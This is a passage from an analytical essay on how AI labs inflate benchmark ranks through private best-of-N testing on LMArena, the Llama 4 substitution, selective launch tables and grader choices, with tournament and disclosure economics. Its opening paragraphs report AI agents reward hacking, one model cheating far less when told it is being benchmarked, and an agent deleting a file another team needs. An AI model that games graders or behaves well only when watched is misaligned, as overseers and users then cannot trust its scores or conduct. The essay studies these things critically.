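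Cheating also costs a lab money in a way that drilling a test format does not. In one of Faisal's scenarios, an agent told to free up disk space deletes a large file that another team is still using. A customer who suffers this may leave. In the earlier two-lab example, each point of score was worth $2.8 million through its effect on rank. If fooling graders added two points to a lab's score, removing the habit would cost the lab $5.6 million in expected rewards for rank, plus the cost of the work. The lab should still remove it if the habit loses more than that in sales. If evaluators read the records and disallow cheated passes, removing the habit doesn't lower the lab's rank.

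This may explain why labs that sell agents to businesses have put effort into the problem, but it doesn't explain the differences between labs very well, because Google and xAI sell agents too. Differences between generations are almost as striking. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The reward for a high rank probably didn't fall nearly as much between generations. Better graders and better training are more likely causes. If so, the rate of reward hacking would mainly reflect a lab's technique and only weakly reflect its incentives.

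The low rates may also overstate how honest the models are outside tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave models an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

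On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for both. Fable 5.2 also exploited weak scoring in a programming task from TerminalBench, a test of agents' work on a computer. peralice judges that Fable 5.2 takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that its real improvement is in avoiding obvious traps. If that is right, a model can cheat rarely on honesty tests and still get inflated scores on ordinary coding benchmarks, where opportunities to cheat are less obvious and a higher score can still raise a lab's rank.

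## Taking risks for rank: testing many versions and publishing the best

Better training, honest or not, raises a lab's expected score. A lab can also move up the ranking by widening the range of scores it might get. This works when the prize depends on rank, because a lab that would lose anyway is no worse off if it loses by more.

Suppose a lab expects to score 20 points below its only rival. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the lab ranks first about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 30, it ranks first about 25% of the time, although its average score is the same. The leader's chance falls from 98% to 75%, so the leader prefers less variation. Users are also worse off, because the weaker model ranks first a quarter of the time.

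With more labs in the contest, even a lab that is level with its rivals can gain from having more variable scores. If ten labs have the same average score and a standard deviation of 10, and one doubles its standard deviation to 20, its chance of coming first rises from 10% to about 24%, and so does its chance of coming last. Whether the lab benefits depends on the prizes. If only the winner is paid, and the prize is $100 million, the lab's expected prize rises from $10 million to $24 million. If the top five share the money equally, or if prizes decline by the same amount at every place, the expected prize stays at $10 million because the extra good and bad results cancel out. So if the rewards from customers do decline steadily with rank, a lab in the middle of the field has little reason to gamble except for the extra attention that first place brings.

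Contestants usually take risks through their choice of design. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) gives the example of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's 1829 contest to find the best locomotive. One entry, *Cycloped*, was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty* might have been far more powerful than anything before it, but could also fail spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won. An AI lab makes a similar choice when it decides whether to stake a large training run on a method it has tried only at small scale.

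### Whether risk replaces effort

*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) extends Lazear and Rosen's tournament model by letting contestants choose how widely their results vary as well as how hard they work. In the extended model, contestants take high risks and make little effort.

The two-lab example shows why. With a $100 million prize gap and a standard deviation of 10 points in each score, each lab puts in 14 points of effort at a cost of about $20 million. Suppose lab A instead makes no effort and picks a plan whose score has a standard deviation of 100 points. It still wins about 44% of the time, so it gives up roughly $6 million in expected prize money and saves $20 million. If lab B also switches to a standard deviation of 100, an extra point of effort hardly affects who wins, so each lab stops at about 1.4 points. Each still wins half the time and spends almost nothing,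 but users get worse models.

Kim and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about effort. In their model, winner-takes-all produces at least as much average effort as any other division of the prize money, for a wide range of cost curves. The conclusions differ because the models allow different gambles. Kim and colleagues let contestants add any noise that averages zero, as long as the final result is never below zero. A lab whose effort is worth 10 points can then reach 100 points at most one time in ten, because its results must average 10 and cannot be negative. A lab that makes no effort cannot gamble at all, so labs can no longer replace effort with risk.

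With the same costs and prize gap as before, each lab in this model puts in about 16 points of effort, slightly more than with fixed noise, and its final result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to about 32. When each extra point costs more than the one before, as it does here, average effort is the same however the prize money is divided, as long as last place gets nothing. Winner-takes-all therefore ties with these other divisions for the most effort, and steeper prizes only make the results more variable.

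Hvide's assumptions and those of Kim and colleagues probably suit different parts of the AI contest. A lab that has done no work can't produce a leading model by luck, so getting near the top does require real effort. But labs already there are far above the floor, and a difference of a few points can move them many places. For a lab looking for the last ten points, a gamble may well cost less than more research.

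Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people respond to prizes in this way. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fang and co-authors, who found in both theory and experiments that more unequal prizes led to more dispersed results. The best-known field test concerns mutual funds, which tend to attract new money when they do well in annual rankings. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) followed 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the remaining months by more than funds that were ahead. When Busse (2001) repeated the test in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* with daily instead of monthly returns, the pattern disappeared. The mutual-fund evidence therefore only weakly supports the idea that those who are behind take more risks.

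### Choosing after seeing the scores

Best-of-N selection is better than an ordinary gamble, because a lab that tests several versions in private sees the results before it has to commit and can discard the bad ones. If the versions' measured scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected highest score = μ + m·σ

where m depends only on the number of versions. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. Going from 10 versions to 27 adds only half a standard deviation, while doubling the spread between versions doubles the whole gain. A lab with this option has a reason to make its versions differ, whether it is behind or ahead.

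Suppose one lab's versions average 10 points below its rival's only entry, and every measured score has a standard deviation of 10. The weaker lab wins 24% of the time if it submits a single version, and 81% of the time if it submits the best of 27. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several private tests.

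Producing several versions may take a lab little extra work. Singh and colleagues point out that development usually ends with several candidates anyway, which differ in their final training and do well on different tests. The lab has to pick one, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide which.

### Luck and real differences

The debate over private testing on Arena is mostly about how much of the gain from publishing the best version comes from luck in the votes and how much from real differences between the versions.

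Luck is the easier part to calculate. When a model meets opponents of about its own strength, the noise in its Arena score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. If all the versions are identical, luck alone produces the following gains.

| Versions tested | Multiple of the standard deviation | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
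|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

If the versions differ, the variance of their measured scores is the sum of two variances:

σ² = σ_true² + σ_noise²

The expected gain then divides in the same proportions. The chosen version's true strength is above average by m·σ_true²/σ, and the remaining m·σ_noise²/σ is luck. Suppose 27 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring version will score about 42 points above the average, of which about 38 are real and 4 are luck. Larger differences between the versions increase the total gain but reduce the part that is luck.

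New votes after a model's release gradually reduce the part of its score that came from luck, but not the rest. LMArena sees this as a reason not to worry. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that LMArena linked from its reply to Singh and colleagues, argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

That is a fair point if Arena's voters want what other users want. Otherwise, part of the real gain still comes from benchmark gaming. Suppose the correlation between a version's strength on Arena and its quality for other uses is 0.5. Then the strongest of 27 versions on Arena would be two standard deviations above average there, but only one above average for other uses.

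### How large the gain is on Arena

Singh and colleagues audited the Arena leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, using combined records of about 2 million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 developers. Those records left out private tests. To find them, the team collected 5,864 comparisons on the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these prompts did not affect the ratings.

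Twenty-seven private models on the main board identified themselves as Meta's. Google had ten and Amazon seven, and the team found none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models appeared only on the image board, bringing Meta's total to 43. Models can be wrong about who made them. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and for two of the 27 Meta models the team had only one answer each. But LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply.

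Only Meta and Arena know the scores of these private versions, so nobody else can say how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulation, but their paper reports it inconsistently: about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary of findings, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text and appendix. A gain of 100 points from the best of 10 would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, which seems far too high for versions of one model. A gain of 50 from the best of 20 would require about 27, which is more believable.

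*Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends entirely on the spread that Singh and colleagues assumed, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high when N, the number of tests, is this small. The exact multiple gives 14 points. So the two sides barely disagree about luck, but they do disagree about how much the versions truly differ and whether choosing the best one is a distortion or a service.

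LMArena calls the boost from private testing minimal. An 11-point lead raises a model's expected win rate only from 50% to about 51.6%, but it can be enough to change the model's rank. On Arena's text board in November 2026, the second-placed model was less than 11 points behind the first.

Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the live site. In one, two identical copies of a Cohere model ended up 17 points apart. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the result did not suggest that the copies differed in quality. But the leaderboard still put them in different places. In 2025, Arena's ranking method took confidence intervals into account, which reduced the problem. By March 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, it no longer allowed ties.

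The other experiment compared two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B that had both reached the final round of the lab's own selection. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. These intervals overlap slightly too, but based on the published margins, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. The two versions probably differed in their appeal to Arena's voters, although Cohere's own tests had rated them about equally. A single pair is too little evidence to estimate the usual spread between a lab's versions, and a lab with a leading model may get a different result.

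First place on Arena has sometimes changed hands so quickly that it suggests labs had versions waiting. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model retook first place the next day. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that one developer could return to first place so quickly without testing several versions at once. The dates don't prove that Google did this, since its second model may have been due that week anyway.

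### Whether every lab had the same chance

Private testing helps a lab's rank most when its rivals don't do it. If every lab publishes the best of 27 equally varied versions, all the scores rise by about the same amount and the order changes little. So it matters which labs knew that they could test privately.

Singh and colleagues say that private testing of several versions was an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. Cohere learned of it only in November 2024, when it asked why visitors were seeing one of its models so rarely. LMArena denies that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, has a policy that it dates to March 1, 2024, which includes a section on unreleased models. LMArena says any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more.

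LMArena also points out that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because Singh and colleagues submitted several of those models to study private testing, which Cohere had never used before. LMArena's promise to state explicitly that private testing is allowed also suggests that its earlier policy had not made this clear. All developers seem to have been allowed to test privately, but some probably didn't know it. A university group with one finished model would have had no other versions to choose from even if it did know.

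Testing private versions also gives a lab more data, because Arena sends users' requests to the models it tests. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the comparisons in their sample, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3% on any day.

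LMArena disputed a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the activity, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two differ mostly because the lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences restrict their use. With those models included, Singh and colleagues' figures come to 38.6%. LMArena says its sampling is unequal because it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

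To find out how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and had another AI model judge the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
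| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. The data evidently taught the model something that helps with the requests Arena users make but not with multiple-choice questions. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment can't show a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. However, that correlation comes from ordinary models and might not hold for a model trained on this kind of data. The training may also have happened to match the biases of ArenaHard's AI judge. A substantial gain on Arena is likely given these results, but the experiment didn't measure it directly.

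Requests also repeat, so a lab with a large share of one month's traffic has already seen part of the next month's test. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement gave Maverick, one of the two models available at launch, a score of 1,417 on the leaderboard, which placed it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", a detail Willison noticed only after reporting the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. According to AINews, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

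Part of the experimental version's advantage came from the length and formatting of its answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it dropped from second to fifth place when Arena adjusted for both. It still ranked far above the released model, so length and formatting can't explain the whole difference.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and that Meta's reading of the policy did not match what LMArena expects from developers. It also added the released version to the site. According to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that model came 32nd, below GPT-4o,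 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

A Meta spokesperson said that the experimental version was one of several the company had tried and that it "also performs well on LM Arena". Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, contradicted that denial. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Many people had left, and LeCun expected more to follow. In June 2025 Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the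 head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and Wang took over a new lab for its most advanced models.

LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he was not a neutral witness. He had little to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, he was leaving to start a competing company, and he regards language models as a dead end. Meta's own small print supports one important part of his account of the benchmarks, that the version on Arena was not the one Meta released. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction rests on his word. Llama 4 also disappointed in other ways, so the reorganisation may have had more than one cause.

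Nobody has shown how this episode is related to the 27 private tests, though people often treat them as one story. Meta may have found the experimental version by testing many and choosing the best, or it may have trained one for Arena from the start. Publishing the best of 27 would have been within Arena's rules if Meta had then released that same model. The problem was that Meta released a different one, so readers took one model's score as evidence about another. By the definitions used here, the substitution was certainly gaming. It was cheating only if Meta knew that it was breaking Arena's policy or misdescribing what it had tested, and the disclosure in the announcement makes that harder to settle.

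Taking the risk also turned out badly, as Maverick held second place for only a few days. Because its weights were public, LMArena could rank the released model. A lab that offers its model only through its own service has more control over which version testers get, so a similar substitution might take longer to discover.

### When it pays to submit copies

A lab can also benefit from luck without private tests, by putting several copies of the same model on the public leaderboard under different names and counting on readers to notice only the highest-ranked one. Hays and colleagues studied when this helps a lab. In their model, voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry method assumes, every entry is public, and a lab gains only when one of its entries comes first on a leaderboard it cares about.

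An extra copy of a model gives the lab another chance at a lucky rating, but it also adds a competitor, which changes everyone's opponents and so shifts all the ratings, including those of the lab's other entries. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift becomes small as the number of votes between each pair of models grows. With enough votes and enough models, an extra copy benefits a lab whenever, on leaderboards that matter to it, the model has a real chance of coming first and there is also a real chance that none of the lab's models will.

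If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each lab ranks first 10% of the time. A lab that enters two copies while the others enter one wins 2 times in 11, or 18%. With five copies it wins 36%, and with ten it wins 53%. If every lab enters ten copies, each is back at 10%, but the same number of voters has to judge ten times as many entries.

Hays and colleagues used simulated votes to test how much extra copies of a model could improve its rank on Arena's largest boards. They treated the ratings on January 1, 2026, as the models' true strengths and added between one and five copies of one model at a time. A single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more, and each further copy helped slightly less than the one before. The gains were largest on the boards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had met at most about 30 times. They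 were also largest for models with many closely rated rivals, as one would expect if a few points of luck can lift a model past several of them.

These gains are in the best rank any copy reaches, so they matter only if readers ignore the other copies. A reader who saw the same model in 4th, 9th and 15th place would learn how noisy the leaderboard is. To hide this, a lab would have to make the copies look like different products, which it can easily do by changing each one slightly. Hays and colleagues don't claim that any lab has done this on purpose. They propose a ranking rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that removes most of the benefit of submitting copies by requiring each lab to rank its own models.

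### What Arena allows now

Arena still allows private testing but has added some protection against lucky scores. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label it adopted on September 18, 2025 is broader and applies to every model that was tested anonymously. Arena hasn't stated in its changelog how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label.

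How well this works depends on what happens to the old votes. Suppose a lab picks the best of 27 identical versions after 1,000 votes each, and luck has added 22 points to its score. If Arena keeps those votes, about 7 of the 22 points remain after 2,000 fresh votes, and 2 remain after 10,000. If Arena discards the old votes, all 22 points disappear at once. Hays and colleagues note that labs can't benefit from lucky private tests as long as the public rating uses only fresh data. Arena is able to do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four boards using only votes since July 1, although it gave no reason in the changelog.

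The "preliminary" label does less to prevent misleading publicity. A new model gets most of its press coverage in its first days, when luck affects its score the most, and a headline about first place may leave out the label.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, set no fixed limit on how many versions a lab may test. A test runs until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the lab withdraws the version. But a lab cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is.

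Arena has tightened the rules on substitution since Llama 4. A lab that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks, and must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. A lab that tests versions anonymously and waits for the public launch doesn't have to give this written confirmation, but it needs fresh votes on the released model.

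The policy also changed in smaller ways during 2026. The April 30 version let a lab choose the standing instructions that its public model receives on the site. The current version drops that sentence and adds a requirement that models be available worldwide. These changes make it more likely that customers can buy the model on the leaderboard, but they don't reduce the advantage a lab gets from choosing whichever of 27 candidates Arena's voters prefer.

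## What labs choose to report

Each lab draws up the results table in its own launch posts, whereas Arena puts every lab's models before the same voters under the same rules. A lab's choices about the table, such as whose figures to use for its rivals, can raise its model's rank without any improvement to the model. Using different Llama 4 versions for different tests, as LeCun said Meta did, is an extreme case. The launches of early September 2026 are a better guide to ordinary practice. Within a few days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

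All four labs reported a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Marie (2026) lists the scores in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*: 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about one and a half tasks. Marie rejects the conclusion that Muse Spark is the best programmer of the four, because the scores come from separate tests under conditions that the labs only partly disclosed.

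### Which benchmarks and which rivals

Leaving out bad results is the simplest way to look like the leader. Suppose two labs have equally good models and test both on 20 benchmarks. Each model will come out ahead on about ten by chance. If each lab publishes only the ten its model won, each table will show that lab's model ahead on every benchmark. If the differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead in each table will be about 2.4 points.

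The September tables are less one-sided. On Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page for developers, the model leads outright on four of 11 rows and trails OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on five. Meta included DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, among those five even though the model had lost the lead that the first Muse Spark held in Meta's own tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the 210-page report that came with Fable 5.1, includes GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in eight rows of its summary table. Fable 5.1 trails Sol in only one, the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2. DeepSWE, where Sol had 73% on the public leaderboard, would have been a second loss, but it is missing from that table and from the seven benchmarks that claudefa.st, an unofficial site, lists from Anthropic's launch table. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score in the body of the document, with the explanation that the benchmark's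 hidden tests often fit only one reference solution and so failed some valid answers. That may well be true, but the same fault could also have lowered rivals' scores, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much it lowered Fable 5.1's.

A lab's choice of benchmark version can matter as much as its choice of benchmark. Meta used version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, where Sol scored 88.8% and Opus 5 scored 86.7%. Anthropic used version 4.0, where Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Sol scored 37.3%. Anthropic argues that time and memory limits distorted results on earlier versions. However, it ran Opus 5 itself and took Sol's score from the public leaderboard, so part of the 15-point gap may come from differences in testing.

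Labs also decide whom to compare themselves with. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's table includes Opus 5 but no Fable model. Fable 5.1 was only a day old, but its predecessor, Fable 5, had been available since at least July. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had compared Muse Spark 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models instead of their latest. Leaving out Fable 5 didn't always favor Meta, since Muse Spark 1.3 outscored it by 1,754 to 1,723 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

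In the benchmark table of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the choice of rivals put Astra first on two tests. Astra leads on DeepSWE by 0.3 points, but the table omits Muse Spark, which scored higher. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic also sells the same model with fewer safety filters to vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9%. Using Fable's score is defensible because Fable is the version most people can buy, but for two other tests OpenAI put Mythos scores in the Fable columns, which it disclosed in a footnote.

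A lab's choice of which rivals to list beside its own score is better evidence that it cares about rank than a high score is. A lab that only wanted to show customers a score of 90% would have little reason to care which rivals were listed. However, readers also need some comparison to make sense of an unfamiliar benchmark.

### Effort, tools and attempts

In launch posts, labs usually report scores from a model's highest effort setting or one near it. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Meta's figures for Muse Spark 1.3 come from a "max reasoning" mode that customers could not use at launch because Meta was still testing its safety. Artificial Analysis gave the best available version a score of 61 on its index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 66.

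Something similar happened in April with the first Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* reports that the model scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when Artificial Analysis tested it, behind models from Google and OpenAI. Meta reported 58% for a "contemplating" mode, in which the system writes several solutions, revises them and combines them. The model may also have had different tools in the two tests.

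OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort levels, which is a small case of best-of-N selection. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had independent noise of 2 points, publishing the highest would add about 2.3 points on average. The real gain is probably smaller, because the levels are tested on the same tasks and some are clearly better than others.

More effort can lower a score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the software company Cognition, a solution fails if it changes files outside the task. Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because at higher levels it added small improvements nobody had asked for. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced the problem, but published the scores without that instruction to keep to the official test. OpenAI ran Astra on the same benchmark with an added message telling it to avoid unrelated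 cleanup and needless test files. OpenAI disclosed the full message and said that it resembles one in its own programming product and that nobody had tuned it for the test.

On the larger of FrontierCode's two sets of tasks, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The added message could easily account for the 0.9-point gap. OpenAI still did not place first, because Fable 5 scored 64.9%.

Tools can make a much larger difference. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code. If a table compared one model with tools to another without them, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the tools.

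Changing how attempts are counted can reverse a ranking of models without anyone running them again. Anthropic ran its Claude models three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of office and web work. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed under three ways of counting those attempts.

| Model | Average of single attempts | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
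|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

Opus 4.8 ranks second, first or fourth, depending on the scoring rule. Fable 5.1 ranks last if one success is enough and ties for first if all three attempts must succeed. A customer who can check the output and try again might prefer the middle column, while one who needs reliability might prefer the last. Anthropic published all three sets of results, including the two in which its new model trails its older ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only Fable 5.1 ran with safety filters, which ended four of its 324 attempts.

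Partial credit has the same effect between labs. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks, Meta's table shows Opus 5 leading Muse Spark 68.3% to 66.9% when models get credit for each step they complete. When only finished tasks count, Muse Spark leads 32.0% to 31.4%, a gap of less than one task. Meta reported both sets of scores, but a lab could put either model ahead by reporting only one.

An older trick is to ask a model the same question many times and submit its most common answer. If a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common of 64 answers is almost always right, so the model gets full credit for a question it usually gets wrong. Darius Emrani, who runs an evaluation company, alleges in *The Benchmarks Game* (2025) that xAI's launch chart for Grok 3 compared the model's best configuration with rivals' standard ones and left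 out an OpenAI model's result from 64 attempts.

### Whose figures stand for the rivals

A lab can run its rivals' models itself or copy published scores. Copying saves money and avoids the suspicion that the lab tested a rival badly, but it mixes figures from different tests. Opus 5 was an established model by September, but its reported score still varied from one lab's launch material to another's.

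| Benchmark | Opus 5 according to Anthropic | According to OpenAI | According to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.8% | 56.4% | not listed |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,824 | not listed | 1,824 |

The labs' reported scores agree on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs for all of them. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Meta's figure is nearly twice the others. Anthropic took its figure from the benchmark's own leaderboard, which uses private tasks. Marie suspects that the labs used different versions, tools, budgets or scoring rules. Muse Spark trails Opus 5 in Meta's own table, and Anthropic places Opus 5 below Fable 5.1. Yet Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark and Anthropic reports 31.4% for Fable 5.1, so comparing those two figures directly would put Meta's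 model far ahead.

The labs partly explain why their OSWorld scores differ. Anthropic used corrected tasks and grading scripts, after reporting faults to the benchmark's makers. OpenAI used the official settings and a subset of tasks that needs no internet connection. Opus 5 scores 5.2 points lower in OpenAI's setup than in Anthropic's. If Fable 5.1 lost the same amount, it would fall from 77.9% to 72.7%, about level with the 72.6% that OpenAI reports for Astra. OpenAI's table gives no score for Fable 5.1, so Astra appears in first place.

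HealthBench Professional, a test on conversations written by physicians, shows why comparing scores from different sources is risky. OpenAI ran three Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Anthropic had used one of its own models as the grader and got scores 2.4 to 4.0 points higher. Both labs ranked Fable 5 first among the three, Fable 5.1 second and Opus 5 third. But Astra's score of 63.4% is 2.5 points above OpenAI's score for Fable 5 and only 0.1 points above Anthropic's.

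Labs have made some effort to treat rivals fairly. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that Meta reported each rival's most favourable result, whether from the rival's own report or Meta's tests, and used the rival's highest effort setting. For programming and agent tests, Meta used rivals' own figures wherever they existed. Meta also warned that its software might not suit other labs' models. It left xAI's Grok 4.2 out of one test because it suspected that the model gave screen positions in a different format, which would have made it look worse than it was.

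Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 on DeepSWE itself and took the other models' scores from the public leaderboard. Both used the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, which makes the comparison more like-for-like than most. But Meta's model wasn't on the leaderboard two days after launch, and Meta gave no margin of error for its 1.4-point lead over the nearest model there.

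OpenAI explains the source of only some of the rival scores it reports. Marie points out that its figures for three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam match Anthropic's to the decimal, and concludes that OpenAI probably copied them. Marie accepts copying a score if the source is given, but objects that a new model may get fresh tests and a long search for good settings while its rivals get only already published scores.

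Many differences in settings have innocent causes. Scores on agent tests depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Marie cites a study in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the underlying model. BenchCAD, a test of engineering drawings, had a typo in its instructions that mislabelled all four camera views. Anthropic fixed it, and the benchmark's maintainers adopted the correction.

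Even a neutral correction can change how models rank. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that when Hugging Face repaired the grading of one mathematics test in February 2025 and rescored 3,751 submissions, the average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places on the overall leaderboard. The old grader had marked correct answers wrong when their format was unexpected, which lowered some models' scores much more than others'. A lab that looks for such faults only where its own model does badly will publish a higher score without saying anything false.

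### Why readers don't treat silence as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect labs to publish all their scores. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose each lab knows its model's benchmark score and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that a silent lab's model scores 50, the average, every lab above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then realise that the labs still silent average only 25, so every lab above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

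It depends on buyers knowing that the lab has a score to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when some firms simply have no information. Let q be the share of labs that ran the test, and suppose buyers can't tell an untested model from a bad one. Untested models average 50. Labs that ran the test hide any score below some threshold t, and the hidden scores average t/2. A lab with a score of exactly t is indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must equal the average of the whole silent group:

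t = [(1 − q)·50 + q·(t/100)·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·(t/100)]

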